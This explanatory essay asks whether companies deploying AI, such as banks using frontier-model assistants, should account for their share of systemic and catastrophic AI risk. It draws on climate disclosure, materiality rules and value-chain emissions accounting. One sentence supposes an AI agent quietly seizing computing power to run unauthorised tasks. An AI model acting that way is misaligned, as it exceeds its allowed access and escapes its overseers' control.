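# Should companies that use AI account for their contribution to systemic and catastrophic AI risk?

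## What would it mean for a company to account for its part in AI risk?

Many large companies now measure and report their part in climate change, a harm that no single company causes. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence think its largest risks are similar in this way. A handful of firms build the most advanced systems, but many thousands of other companies buy and use them. If that adds to the danger, however little, the buyers might have a duty to account for it, as many do for their emissions.

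Itaú, a Brazilian bank, is one such buyer. Its customers talk to its assistant, ia.i, in ordinary language. OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026) reports that ia.i started with about 300,000 people and that the bank aims to offer it to every customer by the end of 2026. Itaú is a deployer, a company that uses an AI system in its work or products, usually one it bought rather than built. OpenAI is a developer, a company that trains AI models. It is also a frontier developer, because it trains frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

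The distinction between developing AI and using it matters because developers and users control different things. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 200 of the world's largest companies, gives the example of a hospital that uses an image-recognition model to look for skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to check returned goods. Each decides how to use the model, but neither had any say in how the developer trained it.

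### How many companies are deployers?

Many large companies now use AI, though estimates vary with who is asked and how the question is worded. Every two weeks, the US government asks a large sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. In spring 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and 33.9% for finance and insurance firms of all sizes, compared with 19.8% for all businesses. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Willison (2026), charts the Bureau's data and shows the large-firm figure reaching 40.7% by early October, averaged over six rounds of the survey. Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". About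 12% of large firms answered yes to that question in September 2025.

The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees used at least one AI technology. Of those that did, only 9% said they used it extensively.

Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. In the consultancy McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one business function, and 44% said AI was scaling across their enterprise. The ONS says such gaps arise partly because executives consider whether the firm uses any AI anywhere, while the lower estimates measure direct use by workers or particular business functions.

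The ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are customers of Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, and Barclays uses Anthropic's model Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, according to the PYMNTS trade press article *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026).

### Risk to the bank and risk from the bank

A bank that gives its customers an assistant built on a frontier model takes on new risks. The assistant could misstate the terms of a loan or reveal one customer's balance to another. The developer's servers could fail. In each case the bank loses money, customers or the goodwill of its regulator, so it has good reason to prevent these failures.

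The bank's purchase may also add to risks that fall mostly on other people. The bank's fees help pay for the next, more capable model, and its reliance on a model that many other banks use makes it more likely that one fault would hit all of them on the same day. Saeri and colleagues write that large companies "both bear and generate" a substantial share of the exposure to AI risk. Corporate reporting rules also separate the two, using "financial materiality" for effects on the company's own value and "impact materiality" for effects on people and the environment.

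The interests of the bank and the public sometimes overlap. An AI agent that quietly took over computing power to run unauthorised tasks would be a warning sign of a dangerous model, and the bank would want to stop it for purely commercial reasons. In such cases, ordinary prudence will lead the bank to do much of what is needed. The harder cases are those where the bank could lower the risk to others only by making itself somewhat worse off.

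Systemic risk ordinarily means risk that arises from the links, shared dependence or combined behaviour of many actors. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the term more narrowly, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. If a hundred banks all depended on one simple fraud filter, they would create a systemic risk in the ordinary sense but not under the Act, because the filter is not a general-purpose model.

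Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as more than a million deaths. Thresholds differ between studies. The expert survey that Saeri and colleagues draw on also counted financial losses above $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold because a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

AI's electricity use and the resulting carbon emissions are a separate issue, which companies can handle with ordinary emissions accounting.

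### Why a harm to everyone scores near zero

Large companies use a process called enterprise risk management to handle anything that could stop them meeting their aims. Staff list the risks in a register, score each one for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the two numbers. They then decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else (such as an insurer) or accept it. They review the register as conditions change and report the highest-scoring risks to the board.

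Before any of these steps, the organisation sets the scope of the exercise, its objectives and the criteria for judging how much risk is acceptable, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls risk planning. These choices largely determine how the process treats harm to outsiders. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a bank that applies it will naturally start from its own objectives. A separate guide for safety standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper takes its overall structure from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for its content, because its concern is safety.

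A register for the bank's assistant might look like this, with invented scores.

| Entry | Likelihood (1–5) | Impact on the bank (1–5) | Score | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant misstates loan terms | 4 | 2 | 8 | Testing, human review |
| Customer data leaks | 2 | 4 | 8 | Access limits, insurance |
| Developer's service fails for a day | 3 | 3 | 9 | A second supplier |
| AI causes a worldwide catastrophe | 1 | 5 | 5 | Accept |
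| The bank's own use makes that catastrophe slightly more likely | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

The catastrophe could destroy the bank, so it gets the top score for impact. The bank will still accept the risk, because nothing it can do alone would noticeably change its exposure. The last line covers the bank's own contribution. Most companies would never write it down, because it describes a tiny change in a remote probability and nearly all of the resulting harm would fall on others.

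The bias stems from the origins of risk management. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that most risk management techniques were developed to protect a particular person or company, whereas some of the gravest AI harms fall on society at large. If a terrorist used an AI system to develop a biological weapon, the developer would bear little of the damage. The article recommends environmental risk management as a model because that field often deals with such harms. It focuses mainly on developers, but the companies that use their systems have no better incentives to prevent these harms.

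A company could choose a different scale. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) makes recommendations for the voluntary AI framework of the US standards agency NIST, and is designed to fit into enterprise risk management. Its impact scale, adapted from an existing NIST table, includes effects on "nation or society as a whole" and lists factors that could lead to catastrophe. On that scale, the last line of the register would score 5 for impact. Its likelihood score would still be 1, because a five-point scale can't separate one chance in a thousand from one in a billion. Guidance like this can put catastrophic AI risk on a company's register, but the company needs a finer calculation to see how much its own part matters.

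### The cost that falls on others

An externality is a cost of a company's activity that falls on others and so does not appear in the company's accounts. Suppose the bank can choose between two AI suppliers, and the safer one costs $20,000 a year more. Choosing the cheaper one adds one in a billion to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion, close to a year of global output. These figures are made up.

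The expected cost to the world of choosing the cheaper supplier is $100 trillion divided by a billion, or $100,000 a year. Now suppose that the bank would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage. Its own expected loss is $10. A bank that looks only at its own accounts compares a saving of $20,000 with a loss of $10 and picks the cheaper supplier. If it counted everyone's losses it would compare $20,000 with $100,000 and pick the safer one. The externality is the $99,990 that other people bear. (The bank's real stake may be smaller than $10, since its shareholders cannot lose more than the bank is worth.)

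If 10,000 similar companies make the same choice, and their contributions to the risk add up, the bank's expected loss from all of them is $100,000 a year. The bank would willingly pay $20,000 to eliminate that loss if the others paid too, but paying alone reduces its expected loss by only $10 a year. So each company can act sensibly in its own interest, and all of them can still end up worse off than if they had agreed to buy the safer product.

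The example assumes the one-in-a-billion figure, which is the hardest number to find because nobody can measure it. The argument holds as long as the figure is above zero and the buyer bears only a small part of the harm.

### The comparison with climate change

People compare AI with climate change in different ways and ask for different things. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, an essay published by the Ethics Centre in Australia, compares the efforts to address each risk. The world has responded to climate change with a scientific panel (the IPCC), the Paris Agreement, net-zero commitments and, for listed companies in Australia, compulsory climate disclosures. For the loss of human control over AI, Chatonsky counts a few underfunded safety institutes, some voluntary commitments by developers and a small community of researchers. Chatonsky calls this difference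 an ethical failing, arguing that both risks are "too large, too global and too consequential" to leave to individual goodwill.

Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI firms, somewhat overstates how little exists to address AI risk. The essay does not mention the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce systemic risks. Chatonsky acknowledges the main weakness of the comparison with climate change, which can be measured with thermometers, satellites and ice cores and has a settled vocabulary for what to do. AI risk has nothing equivalent. To address this, Chatonsky proposes an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, which might report every six months. The essay mentions company disclosure as part of the climate effort but does not propose that a bank work out its own share of AI risk.

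Saeri and colleagues focus more closely on companies. They describe how climate reporting moved from patchy voluntary statements to a common framework and then to legal duties, and they place AI at the start of the same path. They want companies to publish which AI risks they face and what they do about them. Outsiders would then learn a good deal about the first four lines of the bank's register, but perhaps nothing about the fifth.

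One economic argument is that AI's customers may care a great deal about a global catastrophe but still care too little about the small extra risk that comes from choosing one developer over another. All of humanity bears that extra risk, and each customer is a tiny part of humanity, so customers neglect it for the same reason that companies neglect their greenhouse gas emissions.

One objection is that safety is an odd reason to choose a developer. Choosing one because it promises "10% less existential risk" resembles choosing a shop because it gives a tenth of its revenue to climate charities. A developer can also publish its safety research, which helps make competitors' models safer too, so it is unclear why a customer should reward a developer for doing the research but not for sharing it. This objection counts against a crude rule of buying from whichever developer seems safest. But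 it does not solve the externality, because a customer that ignores risks to others has no more reason to reward published research than unpublished research.

### Four meanings of "account for"

People who accept the comparison can still mean quite different things when they say a company should account for its part in AI risk. The case of the bank and its two suppliers helps to distinguish these meanings.

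In the weakest sense, accounting for AI risk means that the bank should find out how its use of AI might add to wider risks, and estimate how much if it can. Even without a number for the chance of disaster, a bank that learns that most of its rivals depend on the same model knows something useful about systemic risk.

It could also report what it knows to investors, regulators or the public. Reporting lets outsiders compare companies and put pressure on those that lag behind, but the bank can publish its $100,000 figure and keep buying from the cheaper supplier. Companies have made little progress even on simpler disclosures. About a third of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risks in the public documents that Saeri and colleagues collected in early 2026.

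To weigh the harm in its decisions, the bank would treat the $100,000 as its own cost and so pay the extra $20,000 for the safer supplier. It could do this without publishing anything. Accounting for harm in this sense is more demanding for managers, who would be spending shareholders' money mostly to benefit strangers, even though their competitors might not do the same.

Finally, the bank could pay for the harm through a tax, a compulsory insurance premium or a contribution to safety research. A tax equal to the expected harm from each product would add that harm to the bank's own costs, so it would choose the safer supplier out of self-interest. A flat levy on all AI spending would raise money but would not change the bank's choice, because the cheaper product would still be cheaper. The bank would not need to know its own contribution, as long as whoever sets the charge has a defensible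 way to estimate it.

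## How did climate change enter company risk management?

Climate change entered company risk management mainly as a threat to the companies themselves. Investors and financial regulators wanted to know which firms could lose money from a warmer climate, or from the laws and technologies meant to prevent one. A company's emissions mattered to investors and regulators largely because governments might charge for them.

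### Investors start asking

In the early 2000s the non-profit Carbon Disclosure Project (now CDP) began sending large companies a questionnaire about their emissions and climate risks on behalf of investors. Companies could ignore the questionnaire, but many of the investors were their shareholders. By 2015 the project was passing disclosures from 5,000 companies to investment managers responsible for more than $90 trillion, according to Mark Carney's speech *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (2015). Carney was then governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

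The questionnaires produced a record of emissions, but investors could learn little from it about future profits. Carney connected the two in his speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London. He called climate change a "tragedy of the horizon" because its worst costs will arrive long after the period that today's decision-makers plan for. Central banks look only two or three years ahead when they set interest rates, and about a decade ahead when they work on financial stability. Climate change may be too late to prevent by the time it clearly threatens the financial system.

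Some losses could arrive sooner. Floods and storms already damage property, which Carney called physical risk. People harmed by climate change might sue the companies they hold responsible (liability risk), and the move to a low-carbon economy could cut the value of coal mines, oil fields and the firms that depend on them (transition risk). Carney cited an estimate that the world could burn only a fifth to a third of its proven fossil fuel reserves and still keep warming to 2°C. An investor in a coal company could therefore lose money as soon as the market believed governments would enforce that limit, decades before the worst warming.

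Carney wanted companies to publish figures that investors could compare. Nearly 400 disclosure schemes already existed, with different scopes and formats, so he proposed an industry-led task force to design one voluntary standard. Governments could help by publishing a "corridor" of minimum and maximum future carbon prices. Even a price far below the true cost of the damage from emissions would let companies express their exposure in money.

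### The Task Force's framework

The Financial Stability Board created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in December 2015, with 32 members from banks, insurers, large companies, accounting firms and rating agencies. The task force's final report (2017) recommends eleven disclosures under four headings.

- **Governance:** how the board and managers oversee climate risks.
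- **Strategy:** which risks and opportunities the company sees, how they affect its plans, and how well those plans would hold up in different futures.
- **Risk management:** how the company identifies, assesses and handles climate risks, and how this fits into its overall risk management.
- **Metrics and targets:** the numbers, including emissions from the company's own sources (Scope 1), from the energy it buys (Scope 2) and, "if appropriate", from the rest of its value chain (Scope 3).

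The Task Force wanted these disclosures in companies' annual financial filings, where they would probably be reviewed by the finance chief and the audit committee, who might never see a separate sustainability report. The risk management heading also gave companies a reason to put climate on their risk registers, because they had to explain how climate fit into their ordinary risk management process.

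The framework divides climate risks into physical and transition risks. Physical risks are either acute, such as a cyclone, or chronic, such as rising seas. Transition risks come from policy and law, technology, markets and reputation. Carney's liability risk became part of the policy and legal category.

Nobody can forecast climate policy twenty years ahead, so the Task Force recommended scenario analysis. A company describes several plausible futures and works out how its business would fare in each. It should include one future with warming limited to 2°C or less and two or three others. The scenarios are "hypothetical constructs", so the company does not have to say which one it expects.

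Each year, a hypothetical cement maker sells 10 million tonnes of cement, emits 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and makes a profit of $180 million. Its emissions are hard to cut because heating limestone releases carbon dioxide whatever fuel is used. The company must soon replace its kilns, which last for decades. A cleaner design would cut its emissions by a third but cost an extra $90 million a year. The company assumes that its sales volume will stay the same. It also assumes that cement prices will rise enough to cover two-thirds of the carbon cost of an ordinary kiln, because its competitors face the same carbon price.

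| Carbon price in 2035 | Carbon cost, ordinary kilns | Extra revenue from higher cement prices | Profit, ordinary kilns | Profit, cleaner kilns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $180m | $90m |
| $30 a tonne | $180m | $120m | $120m | $90m |
| $100 a tonne (2°C scenario) | $600m | $400m | –$20m | $90m |

With cleaner kilns, the company's carbon bill equals the extra revenue at any carbon price, so its profit stays at $90 million. With ordinary kilns, it earns twice as much if there is no carbon price but loses money if the price is high. If the board considered only the first and last rows, the cleaner kilns would have the higher expected profit once the chance of the $100 price exceeded 45%.

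The ordinary kilns' 6 million tonnes do the same damage to the climate in every row, but the loss to shareholders ranges from nothing to $200 million a year. That difference is how a company's contribution to climate change became a financial risk to the company itself. The Task Force said in a footnote to its advice on emissions figures that companies with large emissions are likely to face more transition risk than others, because policy and markets will focus on emissions. The same reasoning applies to suppliers and customers. Columbia Law School's *Scope 3 Emissions in Corporate Reporting* (2025) argues that investors need value-chain figures to see whether a company relies on partners that new rules would hurt.

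Transition risk is therefore only a rough measure of the harm a company causes. If investors stop expecting a carbon price, the cement maker's financial risk falls, but its contribution to warming stays the same. Physical risk gives the company little reason to cut its emissions, because its 6 million tonnes barely change the chance of a flood at its quarry.

Many risk managers still had little idea how to score climate risks. The Task Force, citing a 2017 report by the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), attributed this to limited knowledge inside companies, a focus on the near term and the difficulty of putting figures on the effects. In 2018 the WBCSD published joint guidance with COSO, a group of US accounting and finance bodies whose risk management framework many large companies use. The guidance showed how to apply that framework's steps to environmental, social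 and governance risks, so companies could now put climate risks through the same process as fraud or a factory fire. As is usual in risk management, it defined these risks by their possible effect on the company.

### Which effects count?

Reporting rules need a test for what a company may leave out. Financial materiality depends on a matter's effects on the company's own value, and impact materiality depends on its effects on people and the environment. Under double materiality, a company reports any matter that passes either test.

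Suppose dust from the cement works makes people in a nearby village ill, but the dust is legal and nobody is likely to sue. The dust passes only the impact test. A river that might flood the quarry passes only the financial test. The company's carbon emissions pass the impact test, and also the financial test if a carbon price is a realistic prospect.

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), part of the foundation that oversees international accounting standards, uses the financial test. Its climate standard, IFRS S2, came out in June 2023 and turned the Task Force's voluntary framework into requirements that governments could adopt. Companies that apply it must disclose their emissions, physical and transition risks, and scenario analysis. The board's chair, Emmanuel Faber, defended the standards by pointing to their value for investors, saying they bring clarity on the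 "risks and opportunities lying in value chains" (IFRS Foundation, 2025). The Task Force had similarly chosen investors, lenders and insurers as its audience because they bear the financial risk of their decisions.

The main defender of impact reporting is the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes a separate set of standards. In Sustainability Online's *Global Reporting Initiative calls for 'seamless' global sustainability reporting system* (2026), Susanne Stormer of the GRI argues that impact reports help to identify emerging and systemic risks and hold businesses to account for what they do to people and the environment. The GRI sees the two tests as complementary and wants companies to use its standards alongside the ISSB's. It has an interest in that outcome, but by its own count, 80% of companies that report under the ISSB standards already refer to the GRI's as well.

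The European Union wrote double materiality into law with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022. Before the directive, a company could report its climate risks in full without mentioning harm it caused that would never cost it money. The directive made reporting that harm compulsory.

The choice between the tests depends partly on whether the harms a company causes later become costs to the company. If they usually do, a financial test with a long enough horizon will catch most of them, but it will still miss those that never do, which companies have least reason to prevent. For example, the bank that chose the cheaper AI supplier had an expected loss of $10 a year, too small to matter under any financial test. Under an impact test, the bank would consider the $100,000 of expected harm to the world, although a large bank might reasonably call even that too small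 to report.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

By July 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the ISSB standards and 11 more planned to, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). That count includes jurisdictions where using the standards is voluntary. Deloitte's *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* (2026) lists when reporting becomes compulsory. Most of these jurisdictions start with listed companies, banks or other large firms, and many use local standards based on the ISSB's.

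| Compulsory for at least some companies from | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Bangladesh, Türkiye |
| 2025 | Australia, Costa Rica, Malaysia, Mexico, Pakistan, Rwanda, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Tanzania |
| 2026 | Chile, Hong Kong, Japan, Philippines, Qatar, Taiwan |
| 2027 | Bolivia, Ghana, Jordan, South Korea, Thailand |
| 2028 or later | Nigeria, Peru, Uganda |

Several large economies have not made the standard compulsory. Canada and China have issued their own versions but, as of July, had not set a date for making them compulsory. The UK published its version in February 2026 and was considering whether to require listed companies to use it from 2027. The United States has no federal climate disclosure rule in force.

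Governments' reasons for acting have varied. South Korea brought its reporting timetable forward and widened its coverage in July 2026, after conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. Its regulator said that managing climate and energy risks would help protect growth. In June, by contrast, Brazil's securities regulator stopped requiring listed companies to report and let them explain why they had not, so that they could weigh the benefits against the costs.

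The EU made much larger cuts. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called Omnibus I to simplify its sustainability rules. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional deal on it in December 2025 (Clifford Chance, 2026). The Council adopted the final text on 24 February 2026. The directive now covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The original law would have reached many companies with around 250 employees. The package also limits how far large companies can pass reporting duties on to their smaller suppliers.

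The companies still covered have less to report, with compulsory items cut by more than 60% according to XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law*. The shorter standards took effect on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years starting from 2027. They still follow the principle of double materiality.

The Commission justified the cuts as a way to reduce the administrative burden on companies. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, uses legislators' meeting records to argue that closed-door consultations gave too much weight to large corporations and to companies with US links. Its evidence concerns the process, and a narrow consultation can still reach a sensible result. But the cuts show how quickly a legislature can weaken a reporting duty when the companies that bear the cost are better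 organised than the people who benefit. Investor-focused rules have spread further than the EU's approach, although Brazil's retreat suggests that they face some of the same pressure.

### What could play the part of a carbon price for AI?

The prospect of a charge could change a deployer's behaviour even if the charge were far from certain. The bank saved $20,000 a year by choosing the supplier that added $100,000 of expected harm. The safer supplier would be the better choice if the bank saw more than about a 20% chance that the government would charge buyers for that harm in full.

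That calculation assumes that the bank cannot switch products later. A bank with a one-year AI contract can take the cheaper product now and switch when the charge arrives. A cement maker, by contrast, has to choose its kilns decades ahead, and the Task Force noted that climate risks may particularly affect long-lived assets. Transition risk would therefore put less pressure on most deployers than on heavy industry, though it would matter more to a bank that had built its systems around one model and would need years to replace it.

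Liability doesn't have this weakness, because courts can impose costs for past conduct. Carney's example was asbestos, which was expected to cost US insurers $85 billion, though he acknowledged that climate lawsuits had mostly failed. Companies that deploy AI already face liability for their own mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The bank could face a similar claim if its assistant misstates loan terms. But liability gives the bank almost no reason to account for its contribution to a catastrophe, because a claimant would have to connect the bank's fees to a later model and then to the damage done with it, and no company could pay for a worldwide disaster anyway.

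Regulation is the closest counterpart to a carbon price, but it still puts little pressure on deployers. The EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk fall on developers, and its disclosure duties, as Saeri and colleagues point out, consist of notices to individuals and technical documents for regulators. Companies do not have to report the AI risks they face or create. A regulator could still order a dangerous model off the market, and its deployers would then have to replace it at short notice. If regulators were likely to remove the riskiest models first, deployers would have a selfish reason to prefer safer ones. No government has yet published anything like a carbon price corridor that deployers could use to estimate what their contribution to AI risk might cost them.

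Insurance could make companies pay each year for a remote risk. Insurers have done this with the climate, and Carney described Caribbean neighbourhoods where mortgage lending dried up and people abandoned their homes after losing private storm cover. Some insurers have first responded to AI by limiting their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion makes a company bear its own AI losses, which may encourage care, but it doesn't reward the company for choosing a safer developer. Liability insurers also charge only for claims they expect to pay, so a bank's premium won't include its contribution to catastrophic risk until someone can sue the bank for it.

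Customers could leave a bank that uses an AI developer they consider reckless. This corresponds to the Task Force's reputation risk. It is probably the weakest pressure today, because customers rarely know which model their bank uses and have no figures to compare. Investors are better placed to ask companies about AI, as they did about climate through CDP. But companies in general have no common framework for what to report about AI or where. The closest attempt is the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme for AI developers and deployers, which Saeri and colleagues describe as voluntary and unverified.

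The ISSB may bring more AI matters into financial reporting. S&P Global reports that the ISSB is considering changes to six of its industry standards for technology and communications companies, partly because of the rapid spread of AI. A staff paper from July 2026 mentions new rules on data governance and the sector's need for energy, water and critical minerals. All of these could affect the companies' profits. Under the ISSB's financial test, a deployer's contribution to wider AI risk would qualify for disclosure only if it could affect the deployer's own profits.

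## How does value-chain accounting assign emissions to companies?

A company that reports its emissions must first decide which emissions are its own. Most reporting companies follow the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol). The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD) launched this partnership in 1998. The GHG Protocol published its first corporate standard in 2001 and its standard for value-chain emissions in 2011.

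GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) describes how regulators now rely on these rules. The ISSB's climate standard requires companies to measure emissions under the Protocol's corporate standard, and the EU's reporting standards tell companies to take the Protocol into account. California is writing regulations under a law that will require companies to disclose all three scopes of emissions, though business groups have challenged the law in court.

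### Three scopes and fifteen categories

The Protocol sorts emissions by who owns or controls the source. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own boilers, furnaces and vehicles, and Scope 2 covers emissions from purchased electricity, steam, heating and cooling. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from the mines that supply the company's suppliers to the disposal of its products. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company controls its direct emissions but only influences its indirect ones, and that a complete account includes both.

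Scope 3 has fifteen categories. The upstream ones relate to what a company buys, and the downstream ones to what it sells or invests in.

| Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|
| 1. Purchased goods and services | 9. Transport and distribution of sold products |
| 2. Capital goods, such as machinery | 10. Processing of sold products |
| 3. Fuel and energy activities outside Scopes 1 and 2 | 11. Use of sold products |
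| 4. Transport and distribution of purchases | 12. Disposal of sold products |
| 5. Waste from operations | 13. Assets the company leases to others |
| 6. Business travel | 14. Franchises |
| 7. Employee commuting | 15. Investments |
| 8. Assets the company leases from others | |

A value chain has no natural end. An employee's flight burns fuel, but someone also had to build the plane, and the plane factory had suppliers too. The Protocol therefore sets a minimum boundary for each category. For business travel, a company must count the emissions from the fuel but may leave out those from building the plane. For most goods and services it buys, it must count all emissions from the extraction of raw materials until the product leaves the supplier.

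When a company sells a product that uses energy, it counts the product's expected lifetime emissions in the year of sale. If a carmaker sells a petrol car that will emit 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over fifteen years, it adds all 30 tonnes to that year's total.

Most companies' value-chain emissions fall mainly into a few categories. WRI's *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting* cites a CDP analysis of 16 high-impact sectors in which companies had significant emissions in an average of only three of the fifteen categories. A bank's largest category is usually investments. The bank would report its subscription to an AI model under purchased services, counting the data centre's emissions but not the dangers of the model.

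### From activity to tonnes

Companies rarely measure the gas leaving a chimney, and they have no way to do so at thousands of suppliers. They usually multiply two numbers instead:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data is how much a company does or buys, such as litres of diesel, hours of work or dollars of spending. The emission factor is the average amount of greenhouse gas emitted per unit of that activity. To combine different gases, companies convert them into carbon dioxide equivalent, based on how much each warms the planet over a set period, usually a century. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

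Suppose a bank spends $5 million a year on 250,000 hours of call-centre work. It could estimate the emissions in three ways, shown here with invented factors.

| Method | Activity data | Emission factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend-based | $5 million | 0.1 kg per dollar, industry average | 500 tonnes |
| Average-data | 250,000 hours | 1.6 kg per hour, industry average | 400 tonnes |
| Supplier-specific | 250,000 hours | 1.2 kg per hour, from the supplier's own records | 300 tonnes |

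The spend-based method is the easiest because the bank already has the invoices. Its factors usually come from economic models that link each industry's sales to its emissions. Its weakness is that the result depends on the price. If the bank moved to a cleaner call centre that charged $6 million for the same hours, its reported emissions would rise to 600 tonnes, even though its real emissions had fallen.

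The average-data method removes the effect of price but still treats clean and dirty suppliers alike. Only the supplier-specific method gives the bank a lower emissions figure for choosing a cleaner call centre, and it requires a supplier that can and will share its data. Some suppliers can provide only a total for their whole business. If the call-centre company also runs a fleet of lorries, a bank that takes a share of that total will count some of the lorries' emissions as its own.

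The Protocol suggests that companies start with rough estimates for every category and then look for better data where the emissions seem largest. For example, a bank that estimates 500 tonnes of emissions from its call centre and two million from its loans would look for better data on the loans.

### Financed emissions

Financed emissions are the part of a company's emissions that accounting rules assign to its investors and lenders. Many banks calculate them with a rule from the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), an industry group:

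financed emissions = (amount held ÷ the company's equity plus debt) × the company's emissions

If a bank holds $2 million of a company's $100 million of equity and debt, the bank's share is 2%. If the company emits 50,000 tonnes a year, the bank reports 1,000 tonnes. If every lender and shareholder used the same rule, their reported emissions would add up to the company's 50,000 tonnes.

The bank's share of the emissions depends on whether the rule divides its investment by the company's equity alone or by its equity plus debt. Suppose the company has $60 million of equity and $40 million of debt, and the bank's $2 million is in shares. If the bank divided by equity alone, it would report 1,667 tonnes instead of 1,000. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) proposes including debt in the calculation for shareholdings, as PCAF does, so that a dollar of shares and a dollar of loans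 are assigned the same emissions.

The bank's figure can also change while the company's emissions stay the same. Suppose the $2 million is a loan, and a rise in the company's share price increases the total value of its equity and debt to $125 million. The bank's financed emissions then fall to 800 tonnes. The figure also doesn't show whether selling the loan would reduce emissions, since another lender might buy it.

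### One tonne in three accounts

A gas-fired power station emits one tonne of carbon dioxide while generating electricity for a toaster factory. The power station reports the tonne under Scope 1. The factory reports it under Scope 2, because it bought the electricity, and the retailer that buys the toasters reports it under Scope 3. The company that sold the gas would also count the tonne, as an emission from the use of its products.

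This double counting is deliberate. Each company can do something different about the tonne. The power station can switch to a cleaner fuel, the factory can use less electricity, and the retailer can buy from a more efficient factory. If the rules assigned the tonne only to the power station, the retailer's accounts would show no benefit from choosing a more efficient supplier. For this reason, WRI calls the overlap one of the Protocol's greatest strengths.

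Because of this overlap, people can't add up companies' Scope 3 emissions to find the total for a country or an industry, as the GHG Protocol warns. A tax on all three scopes would charge for the toaster factory's tonne at least three times. If the power station eliminates the tonne, all the companies can report lower emissions, but they should not each sell a carbon credit for it. The Protocol tells companies to settle by contract who owns such a credit.

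These problems arise only between companies. The scopes and categories do not overlap within one company's accounts, so the retailer counts the tonne once. Scope 1 figures can also be summed across companies without double counting, because only one company reports each source under Scope 1.

Scope 3 is therefore a poor measure of a company's share of the blame for climate change. If a retailer has a million tonnes of Scope 3 emissions, its suppliers, its customers and their banks are also connected to those same tonnes. The figure is more useful for showing where the retailer might be able to reduce emissions.

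### When the two kinds of accounting disagree

The three scopes use attributional accounting, which assigns existing emissions to companies by fixed rules. Consequential accounting instead estimates a company's marginal contribution, which is the difference between total emissions with and without its activity. The two approaches can lead a company to opposite decisions.

Suppose a manufacturer is choosing between two regions for a factory that will use 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. The first region gets most of its electricity from dams, but they already generate all they can, so the grid operator has to burn more coal when demand rises. The second region has no dams and meets extra demand with gas.

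| | Hydro region | Gas and coal region |
|---|---|---|
| Average emissions per megawatt-hour | 100 kg | 500 kg |
| Emissions per extra megawatt-hour | 800 kg | 400 kg |
| Factory's emissions, attributional | 1,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |
| Factory's emissions, consequential | 8,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |

An attributional account uses the grid average, so it favours the hydro region. But building there would add twice as much carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. If the manufacturer wants to limit the damage from its decision, it should choose the gas and coal region.

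Consequential accounting is better suited to the manufacturer's question, but it is harder to check. The 8,000-tonne figure depends on a prediction about how the grid will respond. If the extra demand leads someone to build a wind farm in the hydro region three years later, the right choice may change. An auditor can check the grid average against fuel and electricity records, but has no record of what emissions would have been without the factory.

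Consequential figures also don't add up to total emissions. If every customer in the hydro region used the factor of 800 kg, their combined reported emissions would be eight times what the region's power stations emit. This would be a serious flaw in a company's annual accounts, but it doesn't matter for a single decision.

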